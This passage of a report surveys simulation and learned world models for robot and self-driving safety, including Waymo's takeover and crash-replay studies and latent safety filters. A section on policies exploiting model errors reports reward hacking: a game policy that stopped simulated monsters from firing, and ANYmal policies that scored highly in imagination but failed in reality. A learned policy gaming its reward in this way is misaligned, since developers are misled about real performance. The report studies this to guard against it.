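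Randomisation has a limit as a safety method because it can vary only the quantities that someone has put into the simulator. A robot can collide with a simulated person a million times at different speeds and angles, and learn to slow down. But if the simulated hob has no temperature, varying its friction or colour will not teach the robot to keep plastic away from it.

### Practising inside a learned model

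Hou and colleagues describe a shift in how developers use learned world models, from checking a policy's proposed actions to serving as the environment in which the policy trains. The usual cycle has five steps:

1. People or an existing policy operate the robot, and software records what happens.
2. Developers fit a world model to the recordings.
3. The policy practises inside the model by reinforcement learning.
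4. The robot runs the improved policy for real.
5. Developers add the new recordings, including the failures, and fit the model again.

The last step is needed because an improved policy reaches situations that the old one never did, where the model has little data.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *WMPO* on a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. They trained a policy on 200 human demonstrations. The policy then made 128 attempts, which they used to adapt a video world model already trained on a large public collection of robot recordings.

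During practice, the policy and the world model generate several complete attempts from the same starting images. A separate network marks each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the update strengthens or weakens its actions in proportion to

(own mark − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the software has nothing to compare, so it discards the group and generates another. Such groups are hard to collect with a real robot, because somebody would have to put everything back in exactly the same position before each attempt.

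The original policy succeeded in 53 per cent of real trials, and the policy trained in the world model succeeded in 70 per cent. A policy that learned directly from the same data, without a world model, reached 60 per cent. With 30 trials each, the gain from 53 to 70 per cent is five extra successes. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −8 to +41 percentage points, so the real-robot result is weak evidence on its own.

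Larger tests support it, although they used a physics simulator in place of the real world. Across four tasks, the average success rate rose from 33.6 to 47.1 per cent with 128 rollouts from the simulator, and to 57.6 per cent with 1,280. The best method without a world model reached 37.3 and 42.4 per cent, respectively. When the team changed the position of the stick, the background or an object's texture, the gain was smaller, from 23.7 to 29.6 per cent.

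Training in the world model also taught the policy to recover from mistakes that were missing from the demonstrations. When the square caught on the stick, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out. The policy trained in the world model lifted the piece, realigned it and inserted it. A household robot would need a similar ability to recover after a glass slips.

But the world model had to learn about failures from real ones. The public recordings contain mostly successes, and Zhu and colleagues report that without the policy's own rollouts, the model's imagined failures were "brittle and unfaithful". At a success rate of 53 per cent, about 60 of the 128 real rollouts would have failed. Failures at this task did little more than waste time. However, an accident that happens once in 10,000 rollouts would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among the 128.

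Like success rates, the marks don't reflect harm that leaves the robot able to finish the task. Developers could train a second network to detect such harm, but that network would need examples too.

*DiWA* (2025) does not repeatedly refit its world model. It improves a policy through 5 million steps inside the model, then runs it on a physical robot without further training. The world model learns from "play" recordings, in which a person steers the robot without a set task. Such recordings are easy to collect and cover a wide range of movements. The policy doesn't need to explore in the real world, but somebody still has to operate the robot long enough to record the world model's training data.

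A follow-up, *Dream to Remember* (2026), began with 100 real demonstrations for each of seven tabletop tasks. It then froze the policy and trained a small module in imagination to steer it. The policy turns random noise into movement, and the module steers it by choosing the noise. This restriction is useful for safety because the robot can largely make only movements that the original policy could already produce. It also limits how well the robot can learn a recovery that the original policy lacked.

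Other methods let the robot learn while it operates. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites DayDreamer, a 2022 system that applied imagined practice to physical robots. One of them, a small four-legged robot, learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a physics simulator. An hour of uncontrolled movement is acceptable for a small robot on an empty floor, but a full-sized humanoid could do a lot of damage in that time.

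### Learning to walk from recordings

*Robotic World Model* (2025) introduced a world model for ANYmal that predicts the robot's body measurements instead of video. Singh (2026) describes its scale in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The initial training used 6 million recorded steps, or about 33 hours at the robot's 50 steps a second. For each update, the policy then practises in 4,096 imagined copies of the robot for 100 steps each, or more than two hours of walking in total.

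Because small errors accumulate over a rollout, the model trains on its own predictions. It predicts one step, uses the result to predict the next, and continues for eight steps. Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the model and compared this method with ordinary one-step training. On all ten recorded episodes left out of training, the model trained on its own predictions was more accurate over 7.4 seconds. The ordinary version was more accurate one step ahead, so a developer who checked only the next step would have chosen the model that was less accurate over 7.4 seconds.

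Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) extended the system in *Offline Robotic World Model* to learn from a fixed set of recordings, with no physics simulator and no further trials until the policy is finished. They report that the resulting walking policy ran successfully on a physical robot, and believe it was the first learned this way. The result is strong evidence that a policy doesn't have to make its own mistakes in the real world.

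In one of the main experiments, though, the recordings came from an expert policy that could already walk. The method lets a new policy learn from an old one without the robot falling over, but someone has to create the old policy first. Physics simulators can produce an expert policy for walking, while for many household tasks the expert is a person steering the robot by remote control.

### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

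In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed how a policy can exploit errors in the model it trains in. They used a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by surviving. They trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of the game, and it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever throwing fireballs.

| Randomness in the model | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
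|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,086 | 193 |
| High | 918 | 1,092 |

A player that moved at random scored about 210 in the real game, so the policy with the near-perfect imagined score had learned nothing useful. Making the model more random made the trick unreliable, so the policy had to learn to dodge. Domain randomisation similarly protects a policy from a simulator's mistakes.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with ANYmal. Like MOReL, their system penalises disagreement between predictions, which here come from five prediction heads trained on the same recordings. The policy trains on a reduced reward:

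reduced reward = predicted reward − *λ* · disagreement

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The invented figures below show how the choice of *λ* changes which behaviour scores best.

| Behaviour | Predicted reward | Disagreement | Total at *λ* = 0.2 | Total at *λ* = 1 | Total at *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange leaping gait | 10 | 6 | **8.8** | 4 | −20 |
| Ordinary walking | 8 | 1 | 7.8 | **7** | 3 |
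| Standing still | 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | **3.5** |

In the experiment, policies trained with a small penalty earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, where the robot collided with things or could not walk at all. With a large penalty, the policies became too cautious. An intermediate value worked best, which the team found by testing the policies outside the model. The imagined reward can't be used to choose *λ* because it would have favoured the policies that failed.

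Singh's audit found that disagreement ranked predictions well by error but greatly understated the size of the errors. After 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 per cent of the time, when it should have done so about 68 per cent of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, their real spread would be about 17 times the predicted spread. Developers can therefore use disagreement to steer a policy towards familiar situations, but not to estimate how wrong a prediction might be.

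The audit also tested whether a more accurate model produces a better policy. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published model on new data, and all of them predicted the next step and the next eight steps better than the original. He then trained policies inside the copies and ran them in a separate physics simulator, where the policies from 13 of the 18 copies failed. Every model he trained from scratch produced a policy that fell over or stood still, including one that predicted the test simulator's next step more accurately than the published model.

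These results are limited because Singh used no physical robot and the models trained from scratch had about 8,000 steps of data, roughly 0.1 per cent of what the original used. Better-funded developers might not have the same trouble. However, the fine-tuned copies benefited from the original training and predicted better, yet most of them still produced bad policies.

The recordings may explain part of this. The published data file contains 200 seconds of one trotting gait, and the robot never falls. A model can predict steady trotting very well but be unable to predict what happens when a robot stumbles, as it does most of the time under an untrained policy. In the published code, the part of the model that predicts contacts and falls also trains only on recorded states, never on the model's own predictions. Singh notes that in imagination, this predictor's output alone determines what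 counts as a fall.

Shorter imagined rollouts give the policy fewer opportunities to exploit errors, and the survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues lists them among the standard precautions. But Zhu and colleagues argue that short rollouts make exploitation worse in another way, because when a rollout ends before the task does, the developer has to reward partial progress, and a policy can collect that reward without finishing. They therefore generate whole attempts and rely on a success detector that scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure combining false alarms and missed successes. Longer rollouts make the reward more reliable but accumulate more error, and the best length probably differs between tasks.

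### Learning from first-person human video

One response to a world model that struggles outside its training data is to give it much more data. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people. The videos cover more than 6,000 tasks and 43,000 kinds of object in homes, shops, factories and schools, and collecting them did not require putting an untrained robot in any of those places.

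The team used a second network to infer a substitute for the missing motor commands from the video. This network compresses the change between two neighbouring frames into 32 numbers, then must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers alone. Because 32 numbers can't describe a whole image, the network has to keep what matters most, which in these videos is mainly the person's movement. The world model learns to predict video from these inferred actions.

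To fit the model to a particular robot, the developers replace the layer that receives actions and train the whole model on that robot's recordings. The recordings can come from just a few places because the human videos supply the variety. A faster version of the model generates almost 11 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer the robot in the generated video live.

The team tested whether training on human video helps with unfamiliar actions, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing. The smaller of two DreamDojo models had about 10 per cent lower squared pixel error on these actions than a model trained without the human video, but did slightly worse on two other measures of image quality. Twelve volunteers also compared videos of unfamiliar scenes. They judged the physics better than the comparison model's 62.5 per cent of the time for the smaller DreamDojo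 model and 73.5 per cent of the time for the larger one.

Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo for planning and did not report training a policy inside it. Five versions of a fruit-packing policy each proposed a movement, the world model predicted the results, and another network picked the most promising movement for the real robot to carry out. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17 per cent over the best single version and nearly doubled the rate achieved by choosing among the proposals at random. The planning test used 10 real scenes. A separate check of how well DreamDojo predicts success used 20, each with a real rollout of about 80 seconds. These were in addition to the robot's own training recordings.

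The limitations the team lists matter more for safety than the averages. DreamDojo is poor at predicting uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving, which are the kinds of movement most likely to hurt someone near a robot arm. Like several of the world models used for testing, it also tends to predict success too often, because it doesn't accurately generate subtle failures. Training on everyday video probably makes this worse, as people seldom film themselves having accidents.

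Dong and colleagues measured how much additional video could help by training world models on 300 to 30,000 hours of it and testing them on recordings from different people and places. For each predicted video, they compared the outlines of the hands and handled objects with those in the real recording. The score is the area the two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match would score 1. Imperfect tracking limits the achievable score to about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

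They then fitted a curve to the results:

*S* = *S*(limit) − *c* · *D*^(−*α*)

where *S* is the score, *D* is the number of hours, and *c* and *α* are constants. When the model also received a drawing of the person's skeleton in each frame, the estimated limit was 0.80 for hands but only 0.565 for objects. A hundredfold increase in video improved the object score by just 0.09. In one example, the best model put the hands almost exactly where they belonged while the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout.

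Making the model four times as large raised the limit for objects by 0.034. At that rate, bringing objects up to the level of hands would take a model several thousand times larger. Training the model to focus on moving objects slightly raised the score at 30,000 hours, from 0.527 to 0.546. The limits are estimates from one family of models and 150 test clips, and a different design might do better. But they suggest that collecting more of the same video won't be enough.

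A camera can't see an object's mass, friction or stiffness, and the robot's hand hides the point of contact as it touches the object. A world model may therefore predict accurately where the kitchen robot's gripper goes and still be wrong about whether the glass breaks. A physics simulator represents contact forces explicitly but has more trouble than a world model with complicated materials. Dong and colleagues suggest combining the two.

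### Overriding a policy before it fails

A world model can also protect a robot while it works. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced latent safety filters, which use predictions to stop a policy before it causes a failure. The filter works with the compressed, or "latent", description of the scene that a world model computes from camera images, so nobody has to define the danger in terms of positions and speeds.

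The developers first label recorded images as safe or failed, for example according to whether a bag's contents have spilled. From these labels, a network learns a margin *ℓ*(*z*) for each compressed scene *z*, which is positive when the scene is safe and negative when a failure has occurred. The filter then needs to know whether the robot can still avoid failure:

*V*(*z*) = the smaller of *ℓ*(*z*) and the best *V*(next scene) that any action can reach

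*V* is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose a robot is tilting an open bag quickly. Nothing has fallen out yet, so *ℓ* is positive. But if the bag is moving too fast for any correction to prevent a spill, *V* is already negative, and an alarm based only on the present image would come too late.

Before each action, the world model predicts the next scene. If the scene's *V* is well above zero, the policy proceeds. Otherwise, the filter replaces the policy's action with the one that has the highest *V*. The robot learns these corrections by practising inside the world model, so it needs no demonstrations of recovery. Nakamura et al. used the method on a real robot arm to prevent it from spilling a bag or knocking over cluttered objects, whether a learned policy or a person was controlling it.

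The filter did need examples of failure, so its training recordings included demonstrations of unsafe behaviour as well as successful runs and random movements. The developers had to cause real failures, and they chose ones that did little damage. In practice, the training circle works this way for many hazards. A team can spill a bag as often as it likes, and the robot can then practise avoiding spills in a predicted world without causing more real ones.

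It is less clear how to handle dangers that nobody has thought of or can safely record. Sinha and colleagues consider systematically generating new dangerous scenarios an open problem, because world models struggle to predict situations missing from their training data. They also point out that a robot with many skills needs a filter that covers an equally broad range of possible failures.

Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy addressed part of this problem in a second 2025 paper. They warn that a latent safety filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Their improved version measures the world model's uncertainty and treats very uncertain predictions as failures, so the robot can avoid some hazards it has no examples of. They set the uncertainty threshold using recorded data, which deals with the kind of scaling error that Singh found in ANYmal's model. The threshold is reliable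 only if the world model's uncertainty rises when the robot encounters something new, and a warm hob that looks cold may not raise it.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also stop the robot whenever it encountered an unfamiliar kettle. False alarms can be dangerous because they give developers and owners a reason to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed its car's emergency braking.

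## Evidence from self-driving fleets

Self-driving car companies have simulated alternative outcomes for years, and some of their cars have since driven many millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Driving is therefore the best field for comparing predictions with what later happened. Most of the published evidence concerns one company, Waymo. The road evidence is also observational, since nobody randomly assigned trips to human and automated drivers.

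### Simulating what a takeover prevented

A test car with a safety driver has a misleadingly good record, because the driver takes over before some crashes can happen. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo estimates the missing outcomes:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the version of the software that was driving at the time.
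2. The software drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
3. The simulator checks whether the car would have been in the same place at the same time as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved as recorded.
4. If so, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded path. After a set response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

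The fourth step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the recording, the car behind never slows, so it would hit the slower simulated car, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

The method is close to counterfactual prediction in the strict sense, but the behaviour model can only remove or soften collisions found in the third step. If another driver stopped because the safety driver swerved, the recording still shows the other driver stopping, and the simulation may miss a collision that would have happened without the swerve. The model also gives one fixed response to each situation, although people's reactions vary. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some apparently harmless takeovers might have prevented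 real collisions.

The study covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a safety driver. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The remaining takeovers and the real collisions made up a total of 47 contacts.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
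| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

From the real collisions alone, the main problem appeared to be other drivers running into the back of the car. The simulations revealed another danger, vehicles that cross or turn into its path. This is probably because a safety driver can brake for a car that runs a stop sign but can do little about one approaching from behind. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight happened only in simulation.

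Waymo adds takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing later software. Schwall and colleagues chose not to report how the newest version would have handled the 2019 takeovers, because engineers had already used those events to improve it. A good score would have partly reflected the developers' prior knowledge of the test.

The takeovers also help Waymo check whether its other tests cover the right situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios that call for sudden braking or steering. Reviewers compared them with the simulated collisions to check for situations on the road that the scenarios had missed. In one case, a new release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Waymo considered the new behaviour more conservative, and the release still met its criteria, so the company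 made no further changes. The decision may have been right, but Waymo both set the criteria and ran the test.

### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Takeovers seldom involve the worst crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) therefore started from fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo operates. The researchers found 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and could use 72. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the reconstructions were for, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and any data the vehicles had recorded.

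The team replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move began the sequence. In 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react.

Replacing a speeding driver with the software could remove the crash just because a law-abiding car would have reached the junction later. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They placed the car far enough back for it to be driving normally before the other vehicle came within sensor range. They then ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

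| Role given to the software | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator (52) | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder (39) | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided 32 crashes as responder, 20 of them without hard braking or sharp steering. The four crashes that it made less severe all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 to 0.7 per cent. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 and the risk from 48 to 37 per cent. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

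The simulated car also avoided all ten crashes in which a pedestrian made the first unexpected move. Nine of those pedestrians were crossing without the right of way, as Elaine Herzberg was when an Uber test car killed her in nearby Tempe.

The other road user never reacted in these simulations, even if the real one had braked. This makes the test harder for the software, because people often brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that in recorded crashes, vehicles slow more and more sharply as the collision approaches. In two existing programs for generating test crashes, vehicles mostly accelerate into the conflict instead. A company that tests its car against these generated scenarios could misjudge which crashes the car can avoid.

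Other assumptions favour the software. Its simulated sensors performed at their average level, police reports rarely record which other vehicles might have blocked the view, and the software only narrowly avoided some of the collisions. Because the team adjusted the timing, the results show how the software handles a dangerous encounter of the same kind, not what would have happened on the day of each crash. They are therefore interventional predictions from a recorded starting point.

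The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the human initiators ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and the engineers designed the software not to do these things. Scanlon and colleagues point out that an automated driver may cause crashes in ways that people don't. An archive of crashes caused by people is unlikely to include those mistakes. In San Francisco in October 2023, for example, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her along.

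### Shadow mode

Companies can also test new software on the road in shadow mode, where it runs in a car that a person or an older version of the software is driving. The new software receives the same sensor data and plans what it would do, but it cannot steer or brake. When its plan differs enough from what the driver does, the car saves the recording. Engineers then work out which was right and add useful cases to their training data or simulator. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would do this in customers' cars.

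Shadow mode adds almost no danger and can draw on every mile that customers drive. But it only compares the software's choices with the driver's, so it can't show where the software's choices would have led. Suppose the new software would drift ten centimetres to the left every second. The person driving keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log shows the same small disagreement repeatedly. If the software were driving, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds.

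The situations in the recordings also result from the current driver's choices. A careful driver leaves a long gap to the car in front, so the recordings contain few short gaps. Disagreements are still a good way to find situations worth simulating.

### Crash rates without a driver

Real driverless miles include the consequences of the software's own choices. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, found significantly fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. On its safety page, Waymo extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

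These percentages depend on how Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo counts its own injury crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, but it counts human drivers' crashes from police records, where many are missing. To correct for this, it assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises their rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use most. The reduction in airbag crashes, also 82 per cent, includes no correction for unreported crashes.

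The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

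The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers, at their overall rate, would have about two crashes in that distance. Waymo's own page reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because they cover different years and IIHS also counted crashes without injuries.

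Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance.

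Part of the difference in injuries arises because many driverless cars have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. In Jang's sample, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the automated vehicles' crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven vehicles' crashes. Counting only automated vehicles with passengers raised their figure to 44 per cent and closed about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars benefit public health, but they aren't evidence that the software avoids crashes.

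Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it includes every US operator that files reports. The results are affected by the fact that operators describe their own crashes. Damage records identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle ran into the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified seven of them. In the descriptions, nearly half of the crashes for which the records name a police agency looked too minor for a police report, almost always because the description didn't mention the police.

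IIHS also relied on company information. Only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a comparison, and companies with worse records have less reason to publish them, so the good results may not apply to other companies.

### Whether the simulations forecast the crashes

The earlier simulations predicted some patterns well. In 2019, Waymo's cars had no real or simulated crashes in which they left the road or hit a fixed object. By June 2026, the driverless fleet had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, while human drivers would have had about 54. The 2019 data included only one simulated crash in which the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles ran into automated vehicles about eight times as often as automated vehicles ran into them.

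The 2019 data were much worse at predicting how often crashes would happen. Eight airbag-level events in 6.1 million miles is a rate of 1.3 per million (95 per cent interval about 0.6 to 2.6), almost the same as Waymo's human benchmark of 1.32 for Phoenix. The driverless fleet's actual rate in Phoenix was 0.30 per million, or about 28 airbag crashes instead of the roughly 120 expected at the 2019 rate.

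The mix of airbag crashes also differed:

| Type of crash | 2019 data, real and simulated | Driverless fleet to June 2026 | Human drivers over the same miles as the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning | 5 | 12 | 241 |
| Rear-end | 2 | 34 | 57 |
| Head-on | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Crossing and turning crashes made up five of the eight crashes in the 2019 data but only 12 of about 79 in the fleet. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even though the two sources define the categories slightly differently. The simulator may have been too pessimistic about these crashes, or Waymo may have used the simulator's predictions to fix the problem, which could have made those predictions wrong. The cars, the software and the cities also changed, so the published figures can't separate these explanations.

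A fair test would use one version of the software in one city over the same months. Waymo could simulate the takeovers in its supervised cars and compare the resulting crash rate with that of its driverless cars. Neither simulation study reports such a test.

The replayed fatal crashes are even harder to check. The software avoided 92 per cent of them across both roles, and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Phoenix. The two figures are close, but the Phoenix one appears to rest on a single crash where human drivers would have had nine or ten, so the true reduction could be as small as about 40 per cent. The simulations also left out any new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that measuring an effect on deaths would take more than 10 billion miles, about 40 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

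The simulations seem to have underestimated how much Waymo's software reduces the risk of being hit from behind. The three crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car turned out the same with the software as with the original driver. On the road, however, IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven ones. Three cases are very few, but the method may also explain the difference. Each simulation starts with the car in a dangerous encounter, so the results don't include encounters that smoother driving prevents.

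### The Waymo World Model

Replays can only use dangers that someone has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model intended to simulate dangers that no one has recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with lasers, as well as camera images, so the simulated car receives both kinds of input.

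Engineers can change a scene by giving the car a different route or driving action, moving other road users and traffic signals, or describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck driving the wrong way, loose furniture on the vehicle ahead, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Waymo says the model can generate situations its fleet has never encountered, because Genie 3 learned about them from video.

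If that works, Waymo can get dangerous examples from the web without driving a car into a flood. But the announcement contains only demonstrations, with no measurements of accuracy. A convincing picture of a flooded street doesn't show whether the simulated lidar reflects off water the way real lidar does, or how much grip the tyres have. Waymo also proposes using the model to test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, and the model can predict that incorrectly even when its video looks realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that two other driving world models often left out the vehicle that had caused the danger.

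Waymo could run a better test with the data it already has. Its fleet has recorded rare events over hundreds of millions of miles, and the company could keep some of those recordings out of training. It could then generate the same events from their opening seconds and compare the sensor data, the movements of other road users and the software's decisions with the recordings. It would probably have very few real recordings of tornadoes or elephants to use.

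### What regulators require of virtual tests

Regulators in Europe accept simulation as evidence, but only together with physical tests. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road. They must show what the simulator can represent, that it is valid for the situation being simulated, and that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the regulation's track tests, which include keeping the lane, stopping for an obstacle and responding to a vehicle that cuts in.

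The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets more detailed rules for judging simulators used to test fully automated vehicles. Authorities consider five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the roads and conditions where the vehicle will operate. The manufacturer must document where the input data came from, check the code, compare the results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The EU still requires physical tests on tracks and roads. The UN has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving.

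Under these rules, a simulator can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. A manufacturer might show that its simulator predicts braking distances on dry roads to within half a metre, but that wouldn't justify using it to predict braking on ice. Manufacturers would find the rules hard to meet with a world model meant to generate events nobody has recorded, because they would have no physical results to compare those events with.

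*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly concludes that neither simulation nor real driving alone provides enough information to decide whether a car is ready. It also describes closed-course tests that check the simulator's assumptions about the car.

### Household and factory robots

Takeover simulation could transfer to any robot that a person supervises. Each time an operator stops a kitchen robot, software could estimate what the robot would have done next and add the case to a library of tests. But this estimate is harder to make for a kitchen robot than for a car. A car doesn't normally touch the vehicles around it, so most of the recording remains usable when the simulated car takes a different path. A kitchen robot touches things all the time, and a recording of one grip can't show what would have happened with a firmer one.

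Shadow mode gives robot companies far less data than it gives car companies. Millions of people already drive cars that can carry the necessary cameras and computers, and their steering and braking are the same actions that the software would take. People cook with their own hands rather than by steering a robot's arms, so a robot company can run new software silently only while an operator or an older policy controls the robot.

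Cars also have one main task. He and colleagues note that an automated car must cope with different cities, weather and roads, while a household robot must handle varied chores and interact with people in many ways. Crashes are usually easy to define and count, and police and insurers have recorded those involving human drivers for decades. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often people break glasses, scald someone or leave plastic on a hob per hour of housework. Without these records, a company could count its robot's accidents but couldn't say whether the robot was safer than a person doing the same chores.

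The scale of Waymo's driving is also hard to match. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, its 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million hours. Ten thousand household robots working two hours a day would need about two and a half years to reach that total, and those hours would cover many different chores.

The staged rollout is easier to copy. Waymo tested with safety drivers first, and in early 2020 only 5 to 10 per cent of its passenger rides around Phoenix were driverless. Those driverless cars stayed on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less and out of heavy rain and dust storms. A factory can do much the same by giving a robot one job in a fenced area and adding tasks as its record improves. A household robot could start with laundry and stay away from the hob, but its maker can't map every home in advance or keep toddlers out of the room where it works.
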